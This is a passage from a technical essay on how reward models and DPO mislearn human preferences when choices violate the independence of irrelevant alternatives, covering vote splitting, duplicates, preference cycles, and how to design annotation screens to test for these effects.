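This is the share that type 1 would receive in mixed sets if people chose at random. On average, a fraction $z$ of the responses in a set are type 1. Sets containing only type 1 contribute $z^K$ to that average, so the numerator is $z - z^K$. The denominator is the probability that a set is mixed.

A logit with equal rewards predicts random choices, which give type 1 a share of $F(z)$. Raising type 1's reward from there reduces the loss if its actual share $p$ is higher than $F(z)$, and lowering it reduces the loss if $p$ is lower. Because the loss is convex in the reward gap, the best gap has the same sign as $p - F(z)$. The model therefore gives the higher reward to the type that is chosen more often than chance would predict from how often it appears, which need not be the type most people prefer.

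The table shows the threshold when 80 percent of the generated responses are type 1, together with the rewards that a logit reward model would learn if 60 percent of people preferred type 1.

| Responses per set | Threshold $F(0.8)$ | Reward of type 1 minus reward of type 2 | Predicted share for type 1 in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.41 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.30 | 43% |
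| 9 | 0.77 | −0.87 | 29% |

With two responses, the threshold is always one half, so the majority wins whatever the mix. With three responses, a 60 percent majority only ties, and with four or more it loses. As the sets grow, $F(z)$ approaches $z$, and type 1 keeps the higher reward only if its share of supporters exceeds its share of the generated responses. A majority larger than $(K-1)/K$ always wins, because $F(z)$ never exceeds that limit, which is 75 percent for sets of four.

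The threshold also rises with $z$. If a language model already writes mostly in the style that people prefer, most screens show more than one response in that style, and a larger majority of people must prefer it for it to keep its reward. A developer who collects new labels on the model's own outputs after each round of training could therefore see a popular style lose reward because the previous round made it more common.

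### From the formula to language models

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on real text, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses to a single prompt. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. They trained reward models based on PaLM 2 XXS, a very small Google language model, using 800 queries. The reward model's accuracy was about 70 percent with pairs, but with sets of one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses it fell below 50 percent, which is worse than guessing between two responses.

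This result follows from the formula. If about 70 percent of the simulated annotators prefer GPT-4's writing, its three responses together receive 70 percent of the choices, less than the 75 percent they would receive if annotators chose at random. Each GPT-4 response gets about 23 percent and the GPT-3.5 response gets 30 percent, so the logit gives GPT-3.5's writing the higher reward.

The experiment shows that a neural network trained on real text can make the predicted error. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because it used one prompt, and language models can respond to extra options differently from people. The choice sets also contained the combination most likely to cause a reversal, with three responses of the popular type. With three GPT-3.5 responses and one from GPT-4, the same preferences would give GPT-4's writing a lead of $\ln 7$, or about 1.95, whereas the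 lead from pairs is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. The order would be right, so checking accuracy on pairs alone would miss the error, but the exaggerated gap would push the policy much too hard towards GPT-4's style.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured vote splitting on more varied material. Eight inexpensive language models answered 200 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. Four other language models then judged the answers in pairs and in sets of three. Some sets contained answers from two closely related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and one from an unrelated model. The researchers then replaced one of the related answers with one from a similarly strong model made by another laboratory. If near-copies split votes, the unrelated answer should do better against the related answer that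 stayed in the set when the third answer is its near-copy than when it is the replacement.

It did so for all four judges, and the log-odds moved by an average of 0.10 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.16). For comparison, the odds of "dog" against "cat" doubled when "feline" appeared, a shift of 0.69. A shift of 0.10 could reverse a majority of up to about 52.5 percent, but not one of 60 percent. The reversal that Xu and colleagues describe depends on duplicates that divide one group's votes completely, and these related models' answers divided them only slightly.

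Pooling different prompts may account for part of even this shift. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, which can make the pooled odds depend on the third answer even if the judges obey IIA on each prompt. Within prompts, the average shift was only 0.03, and its interval included zero, although two of the judges showed a clear shift of 0.12. The within-prompt figure is more relevant to reward models, which score each response given its prompt. However, two samples from one model may be more alike than answers from two versions of it, so the effect could be larger on an ordinary labelling screen.

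The evidence from human raters is more limited. Bakshi and colleagues also analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. Ratings of answers from related models were positively correlated, as one would expect if people liked the same things in both. But vote splitting was clear for only one pair of models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, with a shift of 0.40.

### Training without a separate reward model

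Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the same error. It treats a scaled log-ratio between the new policy and the original one as the reward. For a choice set $S$, the many-option version of its formula is

$$P(i\mid S) = \frac{\big(\pi(i)/\rho(i)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{k\in S}\big(\pi(k)/\rho(k)\big)^{\beta}},$$

where $\pi(i)$ and $\rho(i)$ are the probabilities that the new and original policies produce response $i$. This is a multinomial logit in which $\beta\log(\pi(i)/\rho(i))$ replaces the reward. If DPO fits the shares 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it multiplies the original odds of the long answer against either short one by $(4/3)^{1/\beta}$. That is the same factor of about 18 as before when $\beta$ is 0.1. Xu and colleagues prove the general equivalence between DPO and reward learning followed by policy training, so the threshold $F(z)$ applies to both.

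In the dichotomy model, DPO is safe with pairs because the majority wins every pair. Outside that model, near-copies may still distort the size of the reward gaps. On Chatbot Arena, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive, in log-odds, as the models' scores implied. If people compare two samples from one policy in the same way, a single $\beta$ would misstate the difference in reward between them. The evidence for this is mixed. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, pairs from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as expected, but the training split alone did not show the effect.

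Xu and colleagues also identify two methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), that can fail even when every choice set is a pair. Inclusive learning aims for a policy $\pi$ that reflects the range of preferences in a population, and it models the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ as $\pi(i)/(\pi(i)+\pi(j))$. SLiC raises the log-probability of the preferred response until it exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin.

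Both methods set the odds between individual responses, but a language model generates from all its possible responses at once. Suppose it can write one short answer and ten different long ones, all equally likely at first, and 60 percent of people prefer short answers. Inclusive learning makes the short answer 1.5 times as probable as each long one. Without any penalty for moving away from the original model, the short answer's total probability is

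$$\frac{1.5}{1.5 + 10} \approx 0.13.$$

The policy reproduces every pairwise choice exactly, but only 13 percent of its responses are the answer most people prefer. The error again comes from IIA, because the policy gives each of the ten versions of the long answer its own share of probability, as if they were unrelated answers.

With a margin of 1, SLiC makes the short answer $e$ times as probable as each long one, which gives it a probability of about 21 percent. This holds whether 51 or 99 percent of people prefer short answers. A comparison adds to the loss unless the preferred response's log-probability is at least 1 above the rejected one's. Raising the short answer's log-probability relative to the long ones therefore reduces the average loss until the gap reaches 1, and widening the gap further increases the loss if anyone prefers long answers.

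Standard RLHF and DPO start from the same one-to-ten imbalance, but a small $\beta$ can overcome it. With $\beta = 0.1$, they multiply the short answer's original odds by 58, which gives it a total probability of about 85 percent. Their advantage comes from exaggerating the 60 percent majority, and that exaggeration would be a defect if the developer wanted the policy to write short answers 60 percent of the time.

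### Duplicates elsewhere in the dataset

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) later showed in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that duplicates can also distort a reward model trained on pairs if people disagree about more than two types of response. In their example, three groups make up 40, 30 and 30 percent of annotators. Each group ranks responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ differently, and each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. Overall, $a$ beats $b$ in 64 percent of comparisons, $b$ beats $c$ in 64 percent, and $c$ beats $a$ in 55 percent.

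To see which response the reward model favours, it helps to look at how the fit works. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that a Bradley-Terry model with a free reward for each response orders responses by their average win rate. At the minimum of the loss, the fitted reward $r$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{average}_{y'}\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \operatorname{average}_{y'}\,P(y\succ y')$$

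for every response $y$, where both averages are over the responses $y'$ in the dataset. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a higher average win rate means a higher reward. This is why Bradley-Terry fitting amounts to a Borda count, and adding a response to the dataset changes the average.

Procaccia and colleagues then add $c'$, an exact copy of $c$. For each response, the table sums its win rates against every response in the dataset, including itself, which counts as one half.

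| Response | Total without the copy | Total with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| $b$ | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| $c$ | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| $c'$ | | 1.91 |

Adding a copy of $c$ changes the response with the highest reward from $a$ to $b$, because $b$ usually beats $c$ and now usually beats the copy too. In the dichotomy model with pairs, copies would not change the order, because the type that most people prefer always has the higher average.

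This error differs from context effects in human choices because the annotators see only two responses at a time, and the copy of $c$ doesn't change how they compare $a$ with $b$. A logit cannot reproduce all three pairwise results, and the number of copies determines which results it fits best, so the reward depends on the dataset. Randomly assigning pairs to annotators doesn't prevent this, because the error arises even when every pair has the same mix of annotators.

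A case study by Procaccia and colleagues produced a similar change with text. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A neural network trained on the original dataset gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates and trained it again, descriptions of art came first. The simulation doesn't show how common the problem is, and the researchers expected a plain request to describe Paris to produce more balanced answers than the ones they used. But each response appeared in only one comparison, as often happens in practice, and deleting exact copies would not prevent the error because the added descriptions were near-duplicates.

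Adding a response that is not a copy of an existing one can also reverse the learned ranking. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five rankings as the earlier Borda example, with blue, red and green in place of A, B and C. A reward model trained only on blue and red gives the higher reward to blue, which three of the five people prefer. After green is added to the dataset, red has the higher average win rate. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted reward for red is about 0.31 higher than for blue. The model therefore predicts that red would beat blue 58 percent of the time, but red actually wins 40 percent. In a controlled experiment, a language model trained with standard RLHF also switched away from the majority's choice when the researchers added a third option.

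Leaving out comparisons can have as large an effect as adding responses. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the dataset contains only the first two comparisons, the reward model ranks A first and C last, although most people prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a cycle to show that the result of RLHF depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

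*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that such errors can arise even when labelers agree about what is good, if some differences are harder to notice than others. Suppose A is the best of three responses and C is the worst. C's mistake is obvious beside B but easy to miss beside A, so B beats C 80 percent of the time, while A beats C only 55 percent of the time. If A also beats B 52 percent of the time, the majority prefers the better response in every pair. But A's average win rate against the other two is 53.5 percent and B's is 64 percent, so the reward model ranks B first.

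Pairwise comparisons therefore prevent the reversal in the dichotomy model, but they don't prevent every error caused by duplicates or uneven comparisons. They can also fail to reveal the similarity between responses that caused the vote splitting. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) replaces the logit with a model in which similar responses can have correlated utilities, and proves that pairwise choices cannot in general reveal those correlations, although choices from sets of three can.

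## What two-option labels can and cannot reveal

Many preference datasets contain only pairs of responses, so their labels cannot show whether a third response would have changed the choice. Testing IIA requires comparing the odds of choosing A over B across different choice sets that contain both, but when every set is a pair, only one set does. The labels can therefore fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly even if the same annotators would violate IIA whenever they chose among three or more responses.

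Suppose annotators compare responses A, B and C in pairs, and every comparison comes out 50:50. A logit gives the three equal rewards and predicts that each would get a third of the choices if all three appeared together. But suppose A and B actually make each other look better, so that each has a halo term of 1 when the other is present, and all other halo terms are zero. When annotators see only A and B, both utilities rise from 0 to 1 and the choice is still even. C neither affects the others nor responds to them, so its pairs are even too. With all three on the screen the utilities are 1, 1 and 0, and C's share is

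$$P(C\mid\{A,B,C\})=\frac{1}{e+e+1}\approx 0.16.$$

| Halo term between A and B, in both directions | Every pair | Shares of A, B, C when all three appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50:50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 1 | 50:50 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |
| −0.69 | 50:50 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |

The last row repeats the pet example, with C as "dog" and the other two options as "cat" and "feline". If the halo term is $h$, C's share is $1/(1+2e^h)$, which can take any value between 0 and 1. No number of additional labels on pairs would narrow that range.

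### The product rule

Pairs can show that Bradley-Terry is wrong in a different way. For three responses, the model's log-odds are $r_A-r_B$, $r_B-r_C$ and $r_C-r_A$, which add up to zero. The odds themselves must therefore multiply to one:

$$\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}\times\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}\times\frac{P(C\succ A)}{P(A\succ C)}=1.$$

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer B to C. The odds are 1.5 in both cases, so the logit model predicts odds of 2.25 for A over C, or 69 percent. The model requires the odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A to multiply to one. If only 60 percent prefer A to C, the product is $1.5\times1.5\times(1/1.5)=1.5$, so no rewards fit all three results, although the majority preferences still rank A first and C last. If instead 60 percent prefer C to A, the product is about 3.4 and the majority preferences form a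 cycle. A cycle always breaks the rule, because three odds above one cannot multiply to one.

Detecting a violation takes many labels. With 100 labels per pair, the logarithm of the product has a standard error of about 0.35 in this example. A product of 1.5 has a logarithm of 0.41, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 labels per pair, the standard error falls to 0.18. One label per pair is almost useless for this purpose, because it produces a cycle a quarter of the time even if the three responses are equally good and people choose at random.

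Real labels contain a lot of such noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and favoured the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. That is the rate one would expect if each person picked the response they liked better 80 percent of the time. Repeated labels are also scarce. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes its dataset as the first large one with dense human ratings of alternative responses to the same open-ended query. Nobody can check the rule on a dataset with only two responses per prompt, because the check requires a third.

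Even a reliable violation does not show that responses influence one another. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic counterexample, the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The product of the odds is 8, although each person has a consistent ranking and ignores the other options. The earlier population, in which half of annotators liked short answers and half liked thorough ones, also breaks the rule, but only slightly, with a product of 0.89.

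In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such mixtures of consistent orderings by fitting several Bradley-Terry models at once to pairwise choices. Most of their data came from language models, but they also analysed human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The human choices separated into three orderings. One, with 59 percent of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 percent, favoured high-status people such as doctors and executives.

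The product rule can also hold when IIA fails. In the pet example, every pair splits evenly, so the product is exactly one, yet adding "feline" doubles the odds of "dog" against "cat". Passing the check therefore shows that one reward per response can describe choices between two options, but not that it can describe choices among three or more.

### Why halo terms need choice sets of two sizes

A halo model can fit any set of pairwise results, including cycles. Let $v_A$ be the base value of A and $h_{AB}$ the halo term that B's presence adds to A. When annotators see only A and B, the log-odds of choosing A are

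$$(v_A+h_{AB})-(v_B+h_{BA}) = (v_A-v_B)+(h_{AB}-h_{BA}).$$

The labels determine only this total, so on pairs the halo model reduces to one free number per pair. Adding the same amount to $h_{AB}$ and $h_{BA}$ leaves the total unchanged, which is why the labels could not reveal the halo terms of 1 between A and B earlier. The labels do not determine the base values either. If 60 percent of people prefer A, A may have the higher base value, or it may only benefit more from B's presence than B does from A's. Collecting pairs keeps the choice set constant for each comparison, but it does not remove the other response's influence on the label.

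Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, showed which choice sets would reveal the missing numbers. They studied a pairwise-interaction logit called the context-dependent random utility model (CDM). It has no separate base values, because raising a response's base value has the same effect as lowering the utility of every other response whenever that response is present. For $n$ responses, the CDM has $n(n-1)-1$ free parameters, but pairs supply only $n(n-1)/2$ log-odds. With nine responses, there are 71 parameters and 36 log-odds.

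A model is identifiable if unlimited labels would determine all its parameters, apart from a constant that has no effect on choices. Seshadri and colleagues proved that the CDM is not identifiable when all choice sets have the same size. For example, if every screen has three responses, response A always appears with two others. Lowering A's base value by 2 and adding 1 to each halo term that acts on A therefore leaves its utility unchanged on every screen. On a screen with two or four responses, these changes would not cancel, and the probability of choosing A would change.

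With screens of three responses, a developer can still detect that IIA is false by comparing the odds of A against B when C is the third response with the odds when D is the third, as Corrêa and colleagues did with fruit. But the developer cannot assign a definite value to each halo term. With pairs, even the comparison is impossible because there is no third response to vary.

Seshadri and colleagues also proved that the CDM is identifiable if the data cover all choice sets of two different sizes, at least one of which is neither 2 nor $n$. With four responses to a prompt, all the pairs and all the triples are enough, but all the pairs plus the full set of four are not, since they provide only $6+3=9$ independent log-odds for 11 parameters.

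The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With only three responses, the only set sizes are 2 and $n = 3$, so the data cannot meet it. Yet the three pairs and the triple together provide five independent log-odds, which determine all five parameters. In the earlier example, adding the triple would distinguish between the rows of the table. For an incomplete collection of choice sets, Seshadri and colleagues give an exact test of whether the sets determine the parameters, based on the rank of a matrix built from them.

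The requirement is modest compared with that of a universal logit, which allows every response a different utility in every choice set. The universal logit's parameters are identifiable only if annotators see every possible set, which for nine responses means 502 sets of two or more, compared with 120 pairs and triples. Mixed populations also need choice sets of different sizes. Seshadri and colleagues note that even an equal mixture of two logits requires sets of two sizes.

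Software will still return halo terms for a dataset of pairs. Developers usually add a penalty for large parameters, and the fitting procedure then selects the smallest values consistent with the labels. In the 50:50 example, the procedure would set every term to zero and predict that each of three options is chosen a third of the time. That prediction would come entirely from the penalty, and the zeros would not be evidence that A and B have no effect on each other.

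### Models built for cycles

Researchers who work with games met cycles before developers of language models did. A player may beat a second, who beats a third, who beats the first, because their styles interact. In 2016 Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed the blade-chest model, which describes each player with a skill rating $\gamma$ and two vectors, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. In one version, the log-odds that player $a$ beats player $b$ are

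$$\gamma_a-\gamma_b+a_{\text{blade}}\cdot b_{\text{chest}}-b_{\text{blade}}\cdot a_{\text{chest}}.$$

The product $a_{\text{blade}}\cdot b_{\text{chest}}$ serves as the halo term that $b$ adds to $a$. The model calculates it from the vectors instead of storing a number for every pair. Another version uses distances, giving a player an advantage when their blade is close to the opponent's chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains that two dimensions are then enough for rock-paper-scissors, if each option's blade is at the same point as the chest of the option it beats.

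*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) calls the blade-chest model the state of the art for such matchups. But *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that the model performs well when its vectors have about as many dimensions as there are players, so the parameter count grows with the square of the number of players. The fit is also hard to compute, and *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) reports failing to reproduce the exact published results with the released code. The vectors are no easier to interpret than other halo terms fitted to pairs, since Seshadri and colleagues showed that the inner-product version of the model is the CDM restricted to pairs.

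Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, brought the idea to language models with the general preference model. A network reads the prompt and one response and returns a vector instead of a single reward. With two-dimensional vectors, the log-odds that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$ are

$$s(i\succ j)=v_{i1}v_{j2}-v_{i2}v_{j1}.$$

For vectors of length one, this score is the sine of the angle from $v_i$ to $v_j$. If three responses have such vectors 120 degrees apart, each response scores about 0.87 against the next, so it beats the next 70 percent of the time, and the last beats the first at the same rate. If the second coordinate is the same constant for every response, only differences in the first coordinate matter and the model becomes Bradley-Terry. Vectors with more coordinates add several such terms. Nine responses require nine runs of the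 network, whereas a model that takes two responses as input needs at least 36 runs to compare them all.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four datasets of cyclic preferences. It predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models scored between 50 and 63 percent. The model can therefore represent cycles, but this result is not evidence that human labels contain them, because the researchers constructed the cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings.

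The general preference model scored 82.3 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 74.9 percent for Bradley-Terry. With 8 billion parameters, the general preference model scored 91.9 percent and Bradley-Terry 90.6 percent. These gains probably have little to do with cycles, because each RewardBench question is a choice between two responses, and a model that gives each response a single reward could in principle answer them all correctly. The gains may instead come from the vector being easier to train, an advantage that seems to shrink as the underlying model improves.

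The effect on the policies was less clear. In 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, policies trained with the general preference model beat GPT-4-turbo more often than those trained with Bradley-Terry rewards. But they wrote longer answers in all 12, and their win rates were lower in 10 of the comparisons after correction for length.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that the design, with a fixed number of dimensions, cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. In two dimensions, a response beats only those whose vectors lie within the next half-turn, and three vectors 120 degrees apart never fit in one half-turn. Their model adds an ordinary reward to the cyclic score, so a good response can beat all three. They report a gain of 1.23 percent on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, with the same 2-billion-parameter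 model.

All these models describe choices between two responses. None specifies how people choose when three are shown together, so a developer who extends them to larger sets has to add an assumption that cannot be tested with two-option labels.

### Are cycles inevitable?

Liu and colleagues argue that reward models cannot represent human preferences because cycles in majority preferences become almost certain as the number of responses grows. By their definition, a reward model captures a group's preferences if it gives the higher reward to the response most people prefer in each pair. This requirement is weaker than Bradley-Terry's. If there are no ties, rewards that meet it exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

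Checking sets of three options is enough to detect a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C also beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C instead, then A, C and D form one.

Liu and colleagues assume that at least three labellers each have a strict ranking of all $n$ responses, and that each labeller's ranking is an independent random draw. They prove that

$$P(\text{cycle})\ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

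where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. A short calculation shows why the probability rises so quickly. If three labellers draw from all possible rankings with equal probability, any three responses have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Divide the responses into separate groups of three, and the chance that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. That is 56 percent for 30 responses and 6 percent for 150. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower still, because cycles can also involve responses from different groups.

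Equal probabilities would mean that no response is better than any other. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which each response $i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$. Labellers fill their rankings one place at a time, choosing each remaining response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as the number of responses grows, and the constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of labellers.

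This second version is less damaging to reward models than it appears. Under its assumptions, a randomly chosen labeller prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward $\log\lambda_i$, so majority preferences in the population have no cycles. The theorem's cycles come from majorities within a small panel of labellers, which can easily reverse a close result in the population. A developer who wants to serve all users could reasonably treat such cycles as sampling error.

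Under the theorem, even a single cycle among nearly equal responses also counts as a failure, although ranking them in the wrong order would do users little harm. In a simulation that does not depend on small panels, Liu and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 percent of the mixtures produced a cycle. But real populations are not random draws from all possible mixtures, so this figure does not indicate how often people's disagreements about AI responses produce cycles.

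Some developers remove cycles from their data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that looks for cycles among the labels and corrects or down-weights labels that contradict a reward model fitted to human judgments. This makes sense if most cycles are noise. However, a later test of the product rule on the cleaned labels would partly measure the effect of the cleaning.

### What annotators see and what datasets keep

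Projects differ in how many responses they show on a screen. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed two and asked for a preference on a five-point scale, while InstructGPT's rankings included as many as nine. PRISM and the four-way choices of Ziegler and colleagues fall in between.

InstructGPT varied the number of responses per screen, but each prompt had its own set of responses. To estimate halo terms from such data, a developer would have to assume that the terms depend on features that recur across prompts, such as length or similarity.

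Developers often discard the information that larger sets of responses provide. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, give the example of InstructGPT, whose developers converted rankings into all their pairs. They add that in many academic studies a reward model scores several responses, and the researchers keep only the highest and lowest. Someone who receives the resulting pairs cannot tell which other responses were available.

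Splitting a ranking into pairs can change the apparent preference as well as hide its cause. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the halo terms between A and B are 1. Suppose annotators rank all three by choosing first place from the whole set, then second place as if only the remaining two were shown. A and B each come first 42 percent of the time, and when B comes first, A beats C for second place half the time. In the pairwise labels, A therefore beats C about 63 percent of the time, and so does B, although each would tie with C if only those two were shown.

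The split pairs obey the product rule exactly, so a Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly. It gives A and B a reward about 0.55 higher than C's, whereas labels from separate screens of two would give all three the same reward. A developer with only the split pairs could not detect this discrepancy.

Complete rankings contain more information than two-option labels because a developer can treat each ranking as a series of choices from shrinking sets, as the Plackett-Luce model does. *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) applies the CDM to each of these choices. Because the sets vary in size, enough rankings of the same responses can identify the halo terms. The paper's condition for identifying them requires at least as many rankings as responses.

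Seshadri and colleagues compared this model with the Plackett-Luce model on rankings that were not used to fit either one. For 5,000 rankings of sushi, the average loss fell from 14.24 to 13.47, so the new model gave a typical ranking about twice the probability. It also did better on Irish elections, car races and search results, but not on one collection of other rankings. In the elections, the two models predicted first choices about equally well, but the new model better predicted the places just below the top. They suggest this may be because some voters rank the candidates of one party together.

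That explanation also shows why rankings are weaker evidence of context effects than they seem. Only people who rank A first provide choices between B and C with A removed, and they are not a random sample. In the earlier population of people who liked short or thorough answers, 42 percent would choose B over C when shown only those two. Among those who rank A first, most of whom like short answers, 48 percent put B second. This difference is due to choice-set confounding, because people with different tastes faced different remaining options, but it can be mistaken for an effect of the choice set.

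The method also assumes that a response stops affecting later choices once the annotator has ranked it. In practice, the annotator has already read the response, and it usually stays visible. A choice between the last two of nine responses may therefore differ from a choice between the same two shown alone. Randomly assigning annotators to separate screens with different numbers of responses avoids both problems.

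## How to test whether labels violate the assumption

The simplest test of IIA is to check whether the odds between two responses differ across screens by more than chance would explain. Luce considered such a test in the 1959 book that introduced the axiom. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, recount that a rough calculation led Luce to expect it to take thousands of observations. Later economists mostly worked with choices they could observe but not control, and their tests for such data proved unreliable. A developer who collects preference labels controls what each annotator sees, so they can run Luce's test directly.

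### Designing the screens

For each prompt, the developer first fixes a pool of responses and a list of choice sets to draw from it. The table gives one possible list, in which A and B are the responses whose odds the developer wants to track.

| Choice set | Added response | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | None | Baseline odds |
| A, B, C | An ordinary response | Effect of having a third response at all |
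| A, B, B′ | A paraphrase of B | Vote splitting |
| A, B, B⁻ | B with an obvious mistake | Whether a flawed copy helps or hurts B |
| A, B, A⁻ | A with an obvious mistake | The same for A |

The screen with C is a control. Without it, a developer who saw the odds change after adding a flawed copy could not tell whether the flaw or the extra reading caused the change.

A and B should be close enough in quality that both get a fair number of choices. If 95 percent of annotators prefer A, measuring the log-odds to a given precision takes about five times as many labels as it does at 50:50. The developer should find suitable prompts using labels that are not part of the test. If the first labels on a prompt came out nearly even by luck, the next ones will probably be less even, and the developer could easily mistake this change for an effect of the new screen.

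*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* followed this rule in testing Jev, a commercial AI model that sorts texts into categories. The researchers used a preliminary run to identify the strongest wrong category for each text, then excluded that run from their measurements. They also registered their hypotheses and decision rules in advance, which is useful because comparing many screens makes it easier to find an effect by chance.

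For each prompt, the software then picks a random screen for each annotator. Each person should see only one version of a prompt, to avoid the repeated answers that Huber and colleagues found. Corrêa and colleagues went further and showed each participant each picture only once. The software should also mix small and large choice sets throughout the session because annotators get tired. A developer who also wants to estimate halo terms needs a list of choice sets that identifies them, such as all the pairs and triples from four responses.

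The developer should also randomize and record the order of the responses, because position can change the size of other effects. Adding a category similar to the wrong one moved Jev's log-odds towards the correct category by 0.10 when the new category came last and by 0.18 when it came first.

The paraphrase B′ allows two measurements. One is the change in the log-odds of A against B. The other is the change in the log-odds of A against B and B′ together. If IIA holds and the paraphrase is as good as the original, the odds between A and B stay the same, but B and B′ together are twice as popular as B was alone. If the paraphrase only takes votes from B, as "feline" did from "cat", the odds of A against B double and A's own share stays the same. Jev's results on texts where the wrong category was a serious rival fell between these predictions:

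| Change in log-odds | IIA | Complete vote splitting | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | +0.69 | +0.37 |
| A against B and B′ together | −0.69 | 0 | −0.11 |

The correct category's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas IIA predicted a fall to about 0.49. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability it shared with the original. A developer who measured only the odds between A and B might have concluded that IIA was about half right, although it predicted the correct category's probability badly.

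The flawed copies test for an attraction effect, so annotators should almost never choose them. If B⁻ receives 15 percent of choices, many annotators missed the mistake or did not mind it, so B⁻ is not clearly dominated.

Finally, each screen needs labels from several annotators, so that the developer can measure how much the odds vary by chance. This is especially important when effects have different signs on different prompts. If an added response moves the log-odds by +0.4 on one prompt and −0.4 on another, the average change is zero, although IIA fails on both. Squaring the changes prevents them from cancelling, but random noise then makes the average too large. The Jev researchers therefore ran every option set twice and calculated

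$$y=\Delta^2-\frac{n_3^2+n_2^2}{2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the measured change in log-odds, and $n_3$ and $n_2$ are the differences between the two runs with three options and with two. If the noise is independent from run to run, the average of $y$ equals the average squared true change. By this measure, even an unrelated category that took at most 0.1 percent of the probability typically moved the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 in the two main datasets.

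The study made almost 300,000 calls to Jev for \$6.79, so the same check is affordable for many AI judges. With human annotators, a developer can randomly split each screen's labels in half and use the halves as the two runs.

### How many labels the comparison needs

Suppose 60 percent of annotators choose A and 40 percent choose B when they see only those two. When they also see a flawed copy of A, 66 percent choose A, 30 percent choose B and 4 percent choose the copy. The log-odds of A against B rise by 0.383, from $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$ to $\ln 2.2 = 0.788$.

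With $n$ labels, the variance of the estimated log-odds is about $(1/p_A+1/p_B)/n$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two shares. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent significance level, the true change must be about $1.96+0.84=2.80$ standard errors. The number of labels needed on each screen is therefore

$$n=\frac{2.80^2\left(\frac{1}{0.60}+\frac{1}{0.40}+\frac{1}{0.66}+\frac{1}{0.30}\right)}{0.383^2}\approx 480.$$

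The number of labels needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Complete vote splitting, as in the pet example, changes the log-odds by 0.69, and detecting it takes about 160 labels per screen. Detecting a change of 0.10, the average that Bakshi and colleagues found for related language models, takes about 7,900 if the third response gets a third of the choices. Luce's expectation of thousands was therefore reasonable for small effects.

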